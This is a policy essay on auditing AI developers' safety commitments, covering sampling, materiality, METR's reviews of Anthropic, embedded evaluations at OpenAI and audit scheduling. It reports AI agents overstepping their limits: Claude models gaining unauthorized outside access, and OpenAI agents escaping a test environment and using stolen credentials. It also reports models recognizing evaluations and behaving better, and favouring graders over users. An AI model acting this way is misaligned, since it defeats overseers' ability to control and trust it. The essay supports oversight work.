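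The worst events can be very rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems. It found three incidents. If each took up one transcript, a random sample of 299 transcripts would have missed all three more than 99% of the time.

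Anthropic used AI agents to search transcripts rather than relying on a sample, but it missed an incident because the search left out a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. The company came across those transcripts in August 2026 while gathering material to share with METR. No sampling formula protects against this kind of omission, because a record missing from the list of records cannot be selected. Auditors should therefore build the list from server logs or billing records where possible, rather than accept the one the company supplies.

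Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. AI may well make it practical for auditors to check every record, but they would also have to test the search tool. Taken alone, finding all four known incidents supports 95% confidence only that the tool catches more than about 47% of such cases. To test it further, an auditor could plant several dozen fake incidents among the transcripts and count how many the tool finds.

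Auditors can also use judgment to choose which records to check. They might check every alert that involved the most capable model and every approval signed in the last hours before a launch, then draw a random sample from the rest. The targeted checks are more likely to find a serious breach, but auditors need the random sample to estimate how often breaches occur.

### Materiality and the written finding

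When an auditor finds a problem with a release, the next step is to decide whether the breach is material, meaning serious enough to report. Financial auditors ask whether an error could influence the decisions of someone relying on the accounts, and they usually start from a sum of money, such as a percentage of profit. Safety auditors have no comparable number, since the share of reviews a company skipped doesn't reflect how dangerous each model was.

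To judge how serious a breach is, an auditor can consider what the model could do, how many people could use it and for how long, and whether anybody skipped the review on purpose. If an officer approved a release by email on Monday, the model launched on Tuesday, and the officer filled in the form on Wednesday, the breach is clerical, provided that the email survives. If the officer approved the release only on Wednesday because nobody had mentioned the launch, the breach is material even if the model turned out to be harmless, because the control failed completely. The auditor should set these tests of seriousness before fieldwork, because it is easier to resist a company's arguments about a particular breach when the rule is already written down.

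Government auditors in the United States build a finding from a criterion, a condition, a cause and an effect. In a hypothetical case, the criterion is that the developer's framework requires the safety officer's approval before release. The condition is that the company gave 200 business customers access to a new version on 14 March, with two of the nine biological tests unfinished, and the officer approved it on 20 March. The cause is that the release checklist did not treat a customer preview as a release. The effect is that customers could use the model for six days before anyone knew the full test results, which later proved reassuring.

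The cause is probably the most valuable part of the finding because it suggests that the company released other previews in the same way. The auditor should look for them before writing anything about the year as a whole. The finding should include the reassuring results because they help show how much harm was likely, but the company still breached its promise to finish the tests before the release.

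### The four AI Assurance Levels

How much of this work an auditor can do depends on time and access. Brundage and colleagues sort possible audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The last column gives their January 2026 view of when each level would become feasible.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | a few weeks to a few months | querying several versions of one system, with filters on or off; limited internal documents | dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment | now |
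| AAL-2, moderate | months at least | some of the model's internals; samples of training and test logs; decision records; interviews across departments | negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results | problems in unsampled areas; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | several years | full access to all models; power to examine any system or decision; continuous monitoring | most concealment; large undisclosed training runs; material false statements | deception that compromises the monitoring itself; collusion; tampered hardware supplies | possibly early 2027 |
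| AAL-4, very high | continuous | tamper-evident logs; short-notice inspections; several independently chosen audit teams | deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the top two levels are based on the assumption that large investments begin soon. AAL-4 is partly based on ideas from arms control, and one proposed use is checking compliance with an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

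AAL-1 is poorly suited to testing whether a company kept its promises, because the auditor mostly takes the company's statements at face value. AAL-2 is the lowest level at which auditors look for gaps between policy and practice. A typical AAL-2 conclusion, as Brundage and colleagues word it, is that the auditors "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment". Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

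Illinois does not clearly guarantee auditors the interviews and model access that AAL-2 needs. If a company refused to provide these, the auditor could end up doing something close to an AAL-1 audit and still sign a statement that the company substantially complied.

An auditor with deep access may see secrets worth billions of dollars. To protect them, the company can have auditors work in its offices on equipment that it issues and monitors. But Brundage and colleagues also want to prevent the company from seeing the auditor's tests, since it could then train its models to pass them. Secure hardware might eventually solve both problems by running the tests on the company's model without revealing the model to the auditor or the tests to the company. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

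### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025, and these reviews are probably the closest thing so far to a recurring outside audit of an AI developer. They differ from the Illinois audit in that METR judges Anthropic's argument that its models pose little risk of catastrophe, rather than whether staff followed a rule.

In the August 2026 report, Anthropic gives eight claims to support its view of misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed. Another is that a model is very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. If a model did, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

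In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's conclusion that the risk from such misalignment was low as of July. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

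Jurkovic and colleagues could agree with the conclusion but reject the argument because they had a different reason for thinking the risk was low. They relied mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. If a model can't cause a catastrophe, it won't cause one even if its training went badly. But this reason gets weaker as models become more capable, and Anthropic will then need better evidence on alignment and safeguards than it had in August.

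METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May on an earlier report, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Anthropic relied partly on an internal survey about use of the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse and poorly framed, and METR's own research had found that people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and it had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

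METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of what it had learned since the model's release, including from its own tests and from the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. Auditors in any industry would catch an error like the miscounted answer by checking the original responses. The other objections required knowledge of AI research, so an accounting firm would have to hire people who have it.

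For most of these reviews, METR drew on more than the published text. Its first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), used internal documents, written answers and staff interviews. The following March, METR (2026) faulted the analysis in a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and questioned how sensitive Anthropic's alignment assessment was. The evidence for *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* included an unredacted copy, a draft of an internal review and METR's own measurements. For *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. The October review was based on a single document, unusually thin evidence compared with the others.

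Auditors could help readers by publishing verdicts on both the original and revised versions of a developer's report, as METR did in its March and May reviews. Anthropic revised both reports after METR criticized them, and because METR published both verdicts, readers can see what was wrong with the originals.

### Pilots with deeper access

METR also ran a pilot with four companies at once. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. Companies assessed over the same month are easier to compare than companies audited separately, for different periods and under their own rules.

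Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions. The article also cites Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, who said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

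Three weeks after the announcement, METR published the results of a high-access assessment of how far AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. This is closer to a compliance finding than anything in the October review, because it compares the company's models with a threshold the company set. But a finding of "plausible" would fit poorly in an Illinois report, where the auditor has to say whether the company substantially complied.

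More access did not settle every question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations remained quite uncertain. An auditor can more easily check whether a signature came before a release, because the answer depends on two dates. It will be harder to audit promises that require judgment, such as a commitment to add safeguards once a model can "substantially" speed up research.

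Readers also saw less of the evidence. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. In the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues had much less access but published without redactions, although Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review.

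By the autumn of 2026, METR's access at one company matched or exceeded much of what AAL-2 calls for, roughly when Brundage and colleagues had predicted. METR did not do the months of fieldwork that AAL-2 also requires, and it assessed a risk rather than the company's compliance with its procedures. An Illinois auditor could start from a different part of the same August report, where Anthropic describes the review before a model goes into internal use, and then check that every model went through it.

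## What an audit can fail to inspect

An auditor can test every record correctly and still miss a dangerous model because the audit's scope excluded it or the company never disclosed it. Other gaps come from the framework's wording, the limits of the law, and what staff are unwilling to say.

### Models used only inside the company

Developers use new models internally before selling them, sometimes long before. These models may have wider permissions than any customer's version, such as the ability to change the company's code. An auditor who works from a list of public releases will miss them.

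The Illinois act closes part of this gap by requiring a developer's framework to describe how it manages risk from internal use, and how it reviews safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company. The act does not define "extensively". A model that stays inside the company needs no transparency report, because the act defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. The regular summaries to the state cover "any assessment" of risk from internal use, so a developer that made no assessment apparently has nothing to send.

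Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, so they could miss problems that arose earlier. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing ground and used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's servers to find information they needed for a task. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught this incident, which arose much earlier in development. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one developer answered that its outside safety tests finished only after broad internal deployment.

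Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants developers to let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September 2026. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations that would take part. The terms below come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and from the announcements collected in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

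| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | whether models covertly work against their developers | six people for four months; selected models and training data |
| METR | misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | the first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | six weeks; may publish nothing about internal-only models |
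| Goodfire | what happens inside models during training | works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. By early December Apollo was complaining too. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training", as quoted in Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). OpenAI calls this a mischaracterization. Researchers at Nightingale, another safety group, warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

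These pilots are voluntary, and OpenAI decides their scope. In a compulsory audit, the auditor should first demand a list of every model that staff use, with each model's permissions, and then choose which to examine. The Illinois auditor's right to all "reasonably necessary" materials probably supports that demand.

### Training runs that nobody disclosed

Even that list could omit a large model that a team trained without telling anyone. Brundage and colleagues warn that unannounced training runs could account for a disproportionate share of a company's risk.

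Large training runs use so much computing power that an auditor can look for undeclared ones by estimating how much computing a company's owned and rented chips could have done in a year, then comparing that total with the uses the company declares. Suppose the company has 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 useful operations a second, or 10^20 in total. A training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the state laws, would occupy all of them for about twelve days, or 3% of the year's capacity. If the company can explain only 95% of its computing time, the remaining 5% is enough to hide a run of that size.

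For a company with a million such chips, the same run would use only 0.3% of the year's capacity. No company can account for its computing that precisely without good logs, and some of the unexplained capacity will have innocent causes, such as idle machines and failed jobs. The auditor would also need to check samples of the logs, since a label like "small experiments" could cover almost anything. Contracts with cloud providers would need checking too, because the company may use chips outside its own buildings. Brundage and colleagues point out that a company unable to explain its computing use may not understand its own activities, which would be worth reporting even if no hidden model turned up. At the assurance levels available now, however, auditors can't promise to find a run the company has deliberately concealed.

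### Sound findings about one system, wrong conclusions about the company

Sometimes an auditor examines one system properly, but readers assume the findings apply to the whole company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

An audit that examines only a developer's most visible or best-behaved system can miss problems in the others, a failure called portfolio blindness. A developer may also have research models, previews for partners and versions adapted for single customers, and the public chatbot may well be the safest of them. Anthropic's unfiltered contractor chats were an example of this blind spot.

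Configuration drift occurs when the company changes the filters, tools or other settings around a model after the auditor has tested it.

Parts of an AI system that are safe separately can be unsafe in combination. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still contribute to harm when other software runs it through a long chain of tasks. Strong controls can also keep a model with worrying abilities fairly safe. An auditor who tests only the model could therefore judge it too leniently or too harshly.

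Finally, a company may protect its research systems badly even if it protects its public service well. A thief who copies the model from a research server can run it without the public service's filters. Brundage and colleagues count at least two frontier AI companies that have had research secrets stolen, and think there are probably many more cases the public doesn't know about.

Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should treat the whole company as the main unit of analysis, examining its computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. This is persuasive, but on a fixed budget a wider scope means shallower work on each part. A sensible compromise would be to survey the whole company briefly, then examine in depth the areas where a failure would do most harm. Auditors tend to concentrate on less risky areas instead because, as Brundage and colleagues observe, the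 systems that are easiest to audit are often not the riskiest.

A broadly worded conclusion can also mislead readers about what the audit covered. The evidence can support the conclusion that "the company followed its release procedure for the public chatbot in 2028." But if the auditors write that "the company follows its release procedure," readers may assume the same is true of an internal coding agent that nobody examined.

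### Promises too vague to break

If a framework consists mostly of promises too vague to break, a report of substantial compliance will be accurate and nearly worthless.

Illinois gives the auditor no power to reject a framework for being vague. But the auditor must describe the methods used, and can include a list of the promises that were too vague to test. The list would take little work to produce, and a developer might tighten its wording rather than see the same list published every year. The state agency could also draw on these lists for the annual report it must send the legislature from January 2029, which includes any changes to the act that it recommends.

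### Evidence that readers never see

Illinois lets a developer limit the notes and copies an auditor makes, and a developer that bans both could leave state officials with very little to obtain. The legislature seems to have expected officials to need such records sometimes, because the act exempts an auditor's notes and work papers from public-records requests if the state obtains them.

A partial remedy may be to let auditors explain publicly how restrictions affected their conclusions. Both Transluce and Apollo can do this under the terms of their OpenAI pilots, and Transluce will also publish what access it requested and what OpenAI declined. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights. In exchange, OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information from Transluce's report. It can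 also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence behind a conclusion, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

These rights place little burden on a developer, and they let readers see when an auditor inspected little. The Illinois report must describe "the nature of the information reviewed", but the act doesn't expressly require a list of what the developer refused to show. The state could ask for one in guidance. Someone outside the developer's management should also read the full report. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is better than having no such reader, though a regulator would be more independent.

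### Developers below the thresholds

A frontier developer in Illinois with $500 million or less in annual revenue must publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It doesn't need a framework or an audit.

Revenue is a poor measure of danger, however. A startup could raise billions from investors and train a model as capable as the market leader's before it earned much from customers. The computing threshold could miss dangerous models if researchers find more efficient training methods. A company that used them to train such a model with fewer than 10^26 operations would not count as a frontier developer at all. Government laboratories are also exempt, because the act applies only to nongovernmental bodies.

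The law could instead define the frontier by what models can do. Brundage and colleagues count a general-purpose system as frontier AI if its performance is no more than a year behind the best available. This definition would cover a newcomer that needs little computing power to train a capable model. But somebody would have to measure performance, and a company might not know whether the law applied until it had finished training, whereas it can estimate its computing use in advance. The best approach is probably to keep the present thresholds and let the state agency add individual developers whose models perform like large developers' models in tests of dangerous abilities.

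### Downloadable models after release

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. Users can then switch off the filters and retrain the model to stop refusing requests. The developer cannot monitor the copies or recall them. An auditor who visits a year later can check whether the developer's own service still has its safeguards, but not whether the copies do.

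An auditor can still examine the decision to publish, mainly by checking whether the developer tested the model on the assumption that users would remove its safeguards and retrain it for harmful purposes. OpenAI did this in 2025 before it released its downloadable gpt-oss models, by training versions of them to be as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity. Outsiders reviewed the safety work, and Brundage and colleagues list that review among the promising early examples of third-party assessment. Auditors should examine downloadable models before release, because the developer cannot withdraw them afterwards if the audit finds a problem.

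### Models that recognize a test

Language models sometimes detect that they are being tested, and may then behave better than they otherwise would. A model may have learned during training that certain situations are graded, so this can happen even if it has no plan to deceive anyone.

In September 2025, Anthropic published a system card describing safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In about 13% of transcripts from one set of automated tests, the model remarked that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of this awareness, it misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. In joint research, Apollo and OpenAI also found that awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how models behave. Their further joint work found that as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what a grader seems to want over users' instructions.

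If a model can recognize when it is being tested, a pass may be weak evidence that it is safe. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has some dangerous tendency. The test exposes the tendency 80% of the time in a model that has it, and a model without it always passes. A pass then lowers the probability from 10% to about 2%. But if a model with the tendency recognizes the test 90% of the time and behaves well whenever it does, a pass lowers the probability only to about 9%. A failed test is still informative, so evaluations remain worth running even when a pass deserves little trust.

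Auditors can rely less on staged tests and more on records of ordinary use, where the model has less reason to suspect a test. At OpenAI, for example, Apollo plans to assess the claim that models have not attempted to subvert controls during internal use. Auditors can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they act, but this may become less useful. In their October 2026 letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warn that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Korbak had worked on finding out why the reasoning of OpenAI's Astra models had become harder to monitor.

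The auditor's evidence about human conduct still holds. For example, whether the safety officer signed before the release date doesn't depend on what the model detected. But it is now doubtful that the tests the officer reviewed were worth much.

### Staff candour and the dismissals at OpenAI

Interviews help an auditor only if employees think it is safe to speak openly.

The letter's three signatories, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, worked on safety at OpenAI until the company dismissed them around the start of October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had also brought in METR to examine the incident, and Korbak was the technical point of contact for METR.

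Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, without details, that it fired him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Balesni says the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations. He denies sharing its intellectual property. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, she had been given the access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported the matter within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message.

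OpenAI denies that it dismissed the employees over safety concerns or for speaking out. It said an investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company also said each employee had broken the rules more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," and strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. OpenAI has not disclosed the specific conduct, and METR declined to comment, so outsiders cannot tell which account is closer to the truth.

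The dismissals could discourage candour even if OpenAI's account is entirely right. An engineer deciding what to tell an auditor knows that a colleague whose job was to talk to METR was dismissed, but not exactly why. The cautious response is to answer the auditor's questions briefly and volunteer nothing. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations, which seems right whichever side's account is true.

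The rules for the November pilots are clearer but restrictive. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. An employee with a complaint about management would therefore be unable to raise it with Apollo without the company knowing.

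Sydney Von Arx, the founder of Nightingale, told NPR that interviews help assessors find their blind spots, and objected that none of the four groups can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. A better rule for compulsory audits would let the auditor choose whom to interview, meet them without a manager present, and keep their names out of the report.

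### What whistleblower channels add

Whistleblowers can report problems outside an audit's scope, and can do so at any time. Whistleblowing therefore complements audits well, especially for finding hidden models and pressure on staff. But it is a poor substitute for them, because it depends on someone knowing about the problem and being willing to risk their career to report it.

The Illinois act protects "covered employees", whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the state agency, the attorney general, a federal authority, their managers or a colleague with authority to investigate. This list does not include the auditor, so an engineer who told only the auditor about a skipped review could not clearly rely on the act's protection,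 though the state's general Whistleblower Act might still help. Adding auditors to the list would be a simple improvement.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for reports, send monthly updates to each person who makes one, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. Executives don't receive reports that accuse them of wrongdoing. Auditors should ask to read these reports early in their fieldwork so they know where to look. Employees should be able to trust that their reports to the state will stay confidential, but the act seems to contain a drafting error. It exempts from public-records requests any employee report "made under Section 30", although the whistleblower rules are in Section 20 and Section 30 doesn't mention reports.

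### The PIP breast implants

A well-known warning about audit scope comes from medicine. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide received PIP implants. Throughout the fraud, the implants carried the European safety mark because a German inspection company, TÜV Rheinland, had certified PIP.

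PIP had engaged TÜV Rheinland to assess its quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and checking implants. TÜV Rheinland made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance, but never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later admitted to police that he had ordered staff to hide the unapproved silicone from the inspectors. After French surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptured implants, inspectors from the country's medical regulator went to the factory in March 2010 and found the industrial silicone.

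A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that the company was not using approved silicone. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that inspection bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test products or examine business records. But if they had evidence that a product might not meet the requirements, they had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil their duties. The court left the conditions for compensation to national law, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim later that year. French courts disagreed for years, until the Paris Court of Appeal found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it too.

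An auditor who reads a developer's release procedure but never opens the test results or server logs would repeat TÜV Rheinland's approach. The Illinois act does not specify what an auditor must do after finding signs of a problem outside the agreed scope, so the contract should require the auditor to follow up on them.

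## How long a violation can go unseen

How long a violation stays hidden depends on how often an auditor visits, how likely each audit is to find the violation, and how long the finding takes to reach somebody who can act on it. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times in about ten years without finding the industrial silicone, and twice as many visits of the same kind would probably have made little difference.

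### The expected delay

Suppose a company that is audited every *T* months stops sending its biological-weapons tests to the safety officer before each release, and the lapse continues until somebody discloses it. If the lapse is equally likely to start at any time between two audits, the next audit is on average *T*/2 months away when it starts.

That audit may miss it. If each audit finds the lapse with probability *p*, finding it takes 1/*p* audits on average, so two audits if *p* is one half. The first comes after *T*/2 months on average and each further one adds *T* months, so the average time to detection is *T*/2 + (1/*p* − 1)*T*, or *T*(1/*p* − 1/2). The reporting lag *L*, the time from the audit date until the regulator or the public can read the result, comes on top:

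expected time to disclosure = *T*(1/*p* − 1/2) + *L*

For an annual audit, *T* is 12 months. Illinois sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so any value of *L* is a guess, but four months seems reasonable, with three for the auditor to complete the report and one for the company to post it. A lapse would then become public after 10 months on average if the auditor never misses it, and after 22 months if each audit has a 50% chance of finding it.

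| Average months to disclosure | *p* = 1, *L* = 4 | *p* = 0.5, *L* = 4 | *p* = 1, *L* = 1 | *p* = 0.5, *L* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual audit (*T* = 12) | 10 | 22 | 7 | 19 |
| Twice a year (*T* = 6) | 7 | 13 | 4 | 10 |
| Quarterly (*T* = 3) | 5.5 | 8.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 |

The middle row corresponds to a proposal in Congress. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft, would have large developers retain a licensed auditor twice a year, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026).

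Faster reporting can help as much as more frequent audits. With a perfect auditor, an annual audit reported within a month exposes violations as quickly, on average, as a half-yearly audit reported after four. No audit schedule can bring the average time a violation goes unseen below the reporting lag, *L*. With quarterly audits and a four-month lag, each audit starts before anyone outside has read the previous report.

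More frequent audits help only if they stay reasonably thorough. Suppose a developer splits the budget for one annual audit across four quarterly audits, and each is a quarter as likely to find the violation. If the annual audit had a 50% chance of finding it, each quarterly audit has a 12.5% chance, and the average delay rises from 22 months to 26.5. This probably overstates the delay, since the first week of an audit tends to turn up more than the last. Still, a legislature that quadrupled the number of audits without increasing the budget could easily lengthen the delay.

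### Where the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that a violation starts at a random time, but a company that knows the audit schedule can choose when to start. If it starts just after the auditor leaves, the violation goes unseen for half an interval longer on average. For annual audits, this raises the averages by six months, to 16 and 28 months.

A more serious problem is the assumption that every audit has the same, independent chance of success. An auditor who missed a lapse because it concerned a model outside the scope will probably miss it again next year for the same reason. If half of all lapses are easy to find (*p* = 0.9) and half are hard (*p* = 0.1), the average probability is still one half, but the average delay under annual audits rises from 22 months to about 65, because the hard ones take nearly ten years to find. Changing the auditor, or at least the methods and the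 areas examined, should make repeated misses less likely.

The value of *p* also depends on whether auditors report what they find. An experiment on auditors' pay in the Indian state of Gujarat tested this.

Some violations end before an auditor checks for them. If a company switches off a filter for one month, an auditor who visits annually and checks only the current settings has a one in twelve chance of catching it. An auditor who reads a year of logs can still find the gap, but gets only one good chance, because the next audit will concentrate on the next year's logs. Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for its contractors' chats for about eleven months, so an annual visit would have had about an eleven in twelve chance of falling in that period, but the auditor would still have needed to know that those chats existed.

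Some lapses also last longer than the average. If each audit has a one-half chance of catching a lapse (*p* = 1/2), one lapse in eight goes undetected through three annual audits and so lasts more than two years before anyone finds it.

### How much changes in ten months

Anthropic's record in the first half of 2026 gives a rough idea of how long a violation can go unseen. On 11 February the company published a report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, then a new model, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, followed on 7 April. The company also had Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by 12 June, when the US Department of Commerce restricted foreign access to both, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework*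 (2026).

So one or two new models appeared about every two months. At that pace, five more releases would follow during a 10-month delay and eleven during a 22-month one. This is a small sample, covering one company over four months, and the dates are those of reports and a restriction, not launches. But even a developer working at half this pace could release two or three models before an annual audit disclosed a lapse.

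The pace matters more for some violations than for others. If one model lacks a filter, the danger may end when the company retires that model, before the audit report comes out. If staff have stopped following the release procedure, the violation recurs with every new model.

### Four ways to trigger an audit

Besides scheduled audits, a law could require an audit after an event, such as a release or an incident, or let auditors arrive at random or with little notice. Software could monitor some things continuously.

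| Trigger | Good at finding | Likely to miss | Main burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | slow-moving faults, such as a safety officer with no real authority | brief breaches; changes made after the visit | weeks of staff time, though at a predictable date |
| Event | untested releases; a poor response to an incident | faults between events; events that the company doesn't declare | auditors must be available whenever the company launches |
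| Random or short notice | records that staff would otherwise tidy up | rare breaches that no visit happens to catch | disruption; auditors need security clearance in advance |
| Continuous | disabled filters, changed settings, unexpected network access | poor judgment; anything nobody thought to monitor | false alarms; a permanent connection that thieves could exploit |

Brundage and colleagues want to combine several of these. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture in depth at intervals, because these change slowly, and would review major changes, such as new releases, as they happen. Automated monitoring would cover whatever changes fastest, such as the behaviour of a company's API. This division is sensible, but it leaves open who decides what counts as a major change, and a company that has to pay for a review of every new release has a reason to call its next model an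 update.

Release-triggered reviews would suit the safety officer's sign-off particularly well, because the auditor could check it within weeks of each launch, while the engineers still remember what happened. At Anthropic's pace, that would mean about six reviews a year, so each would have to be small. If a company used a model internally for months before launching it, the reviews would not cover that period unless extensive internal use also triggered one.

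Random visits prevent a company from planning around the auditor, but they lengthen the average delay before a lapse is found. If visits arrive entirely at random and average one a year, the expected wait from the start of a lapse to the next visit is 12 months, compared with 6 under a fixed annual schedule, because a lapse is more likely to start in a long gap between visits than in a short one. With a perfect auditor and a four-month lag, the average delay is then 16 months. A scheming company could get the same delay under a fixed schedule by starting its lapse the day after the auditor left, so random visits remove the schemer's advantage mostly by lengthening the delay for everyone else.

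A compromise is to visit once in each calendar year, on a random date. Compared with visiting on the same date every year, this adds only one month to the average time a violation goes unseen. But a company visited in March knows that the next visit won't come before January, so the auditor should make an occasional second visit.

An auditor can also inspect an AI developer without visiting. An auditor with standing access could ask at nine in the morning for the previous day's log of overrides and expect it by noon. This would disrupt very little and leave almost no time to alter the log.

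### What happens in hospitals during surprise inspections

Good evidence on surprise inspections comes from American hospitals. According to AcademyHealth, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, inspects them without warning every 18 to 36 months, for a week each time. A hospital that loses its accreditation can suffer badly, so staff take the week seriously. The dates don't depend on who the patients are, so patients who arrive during an inspection should be much like those who arrive shortly before or after, and comparing the two groups works somewhat like a randomized trial.

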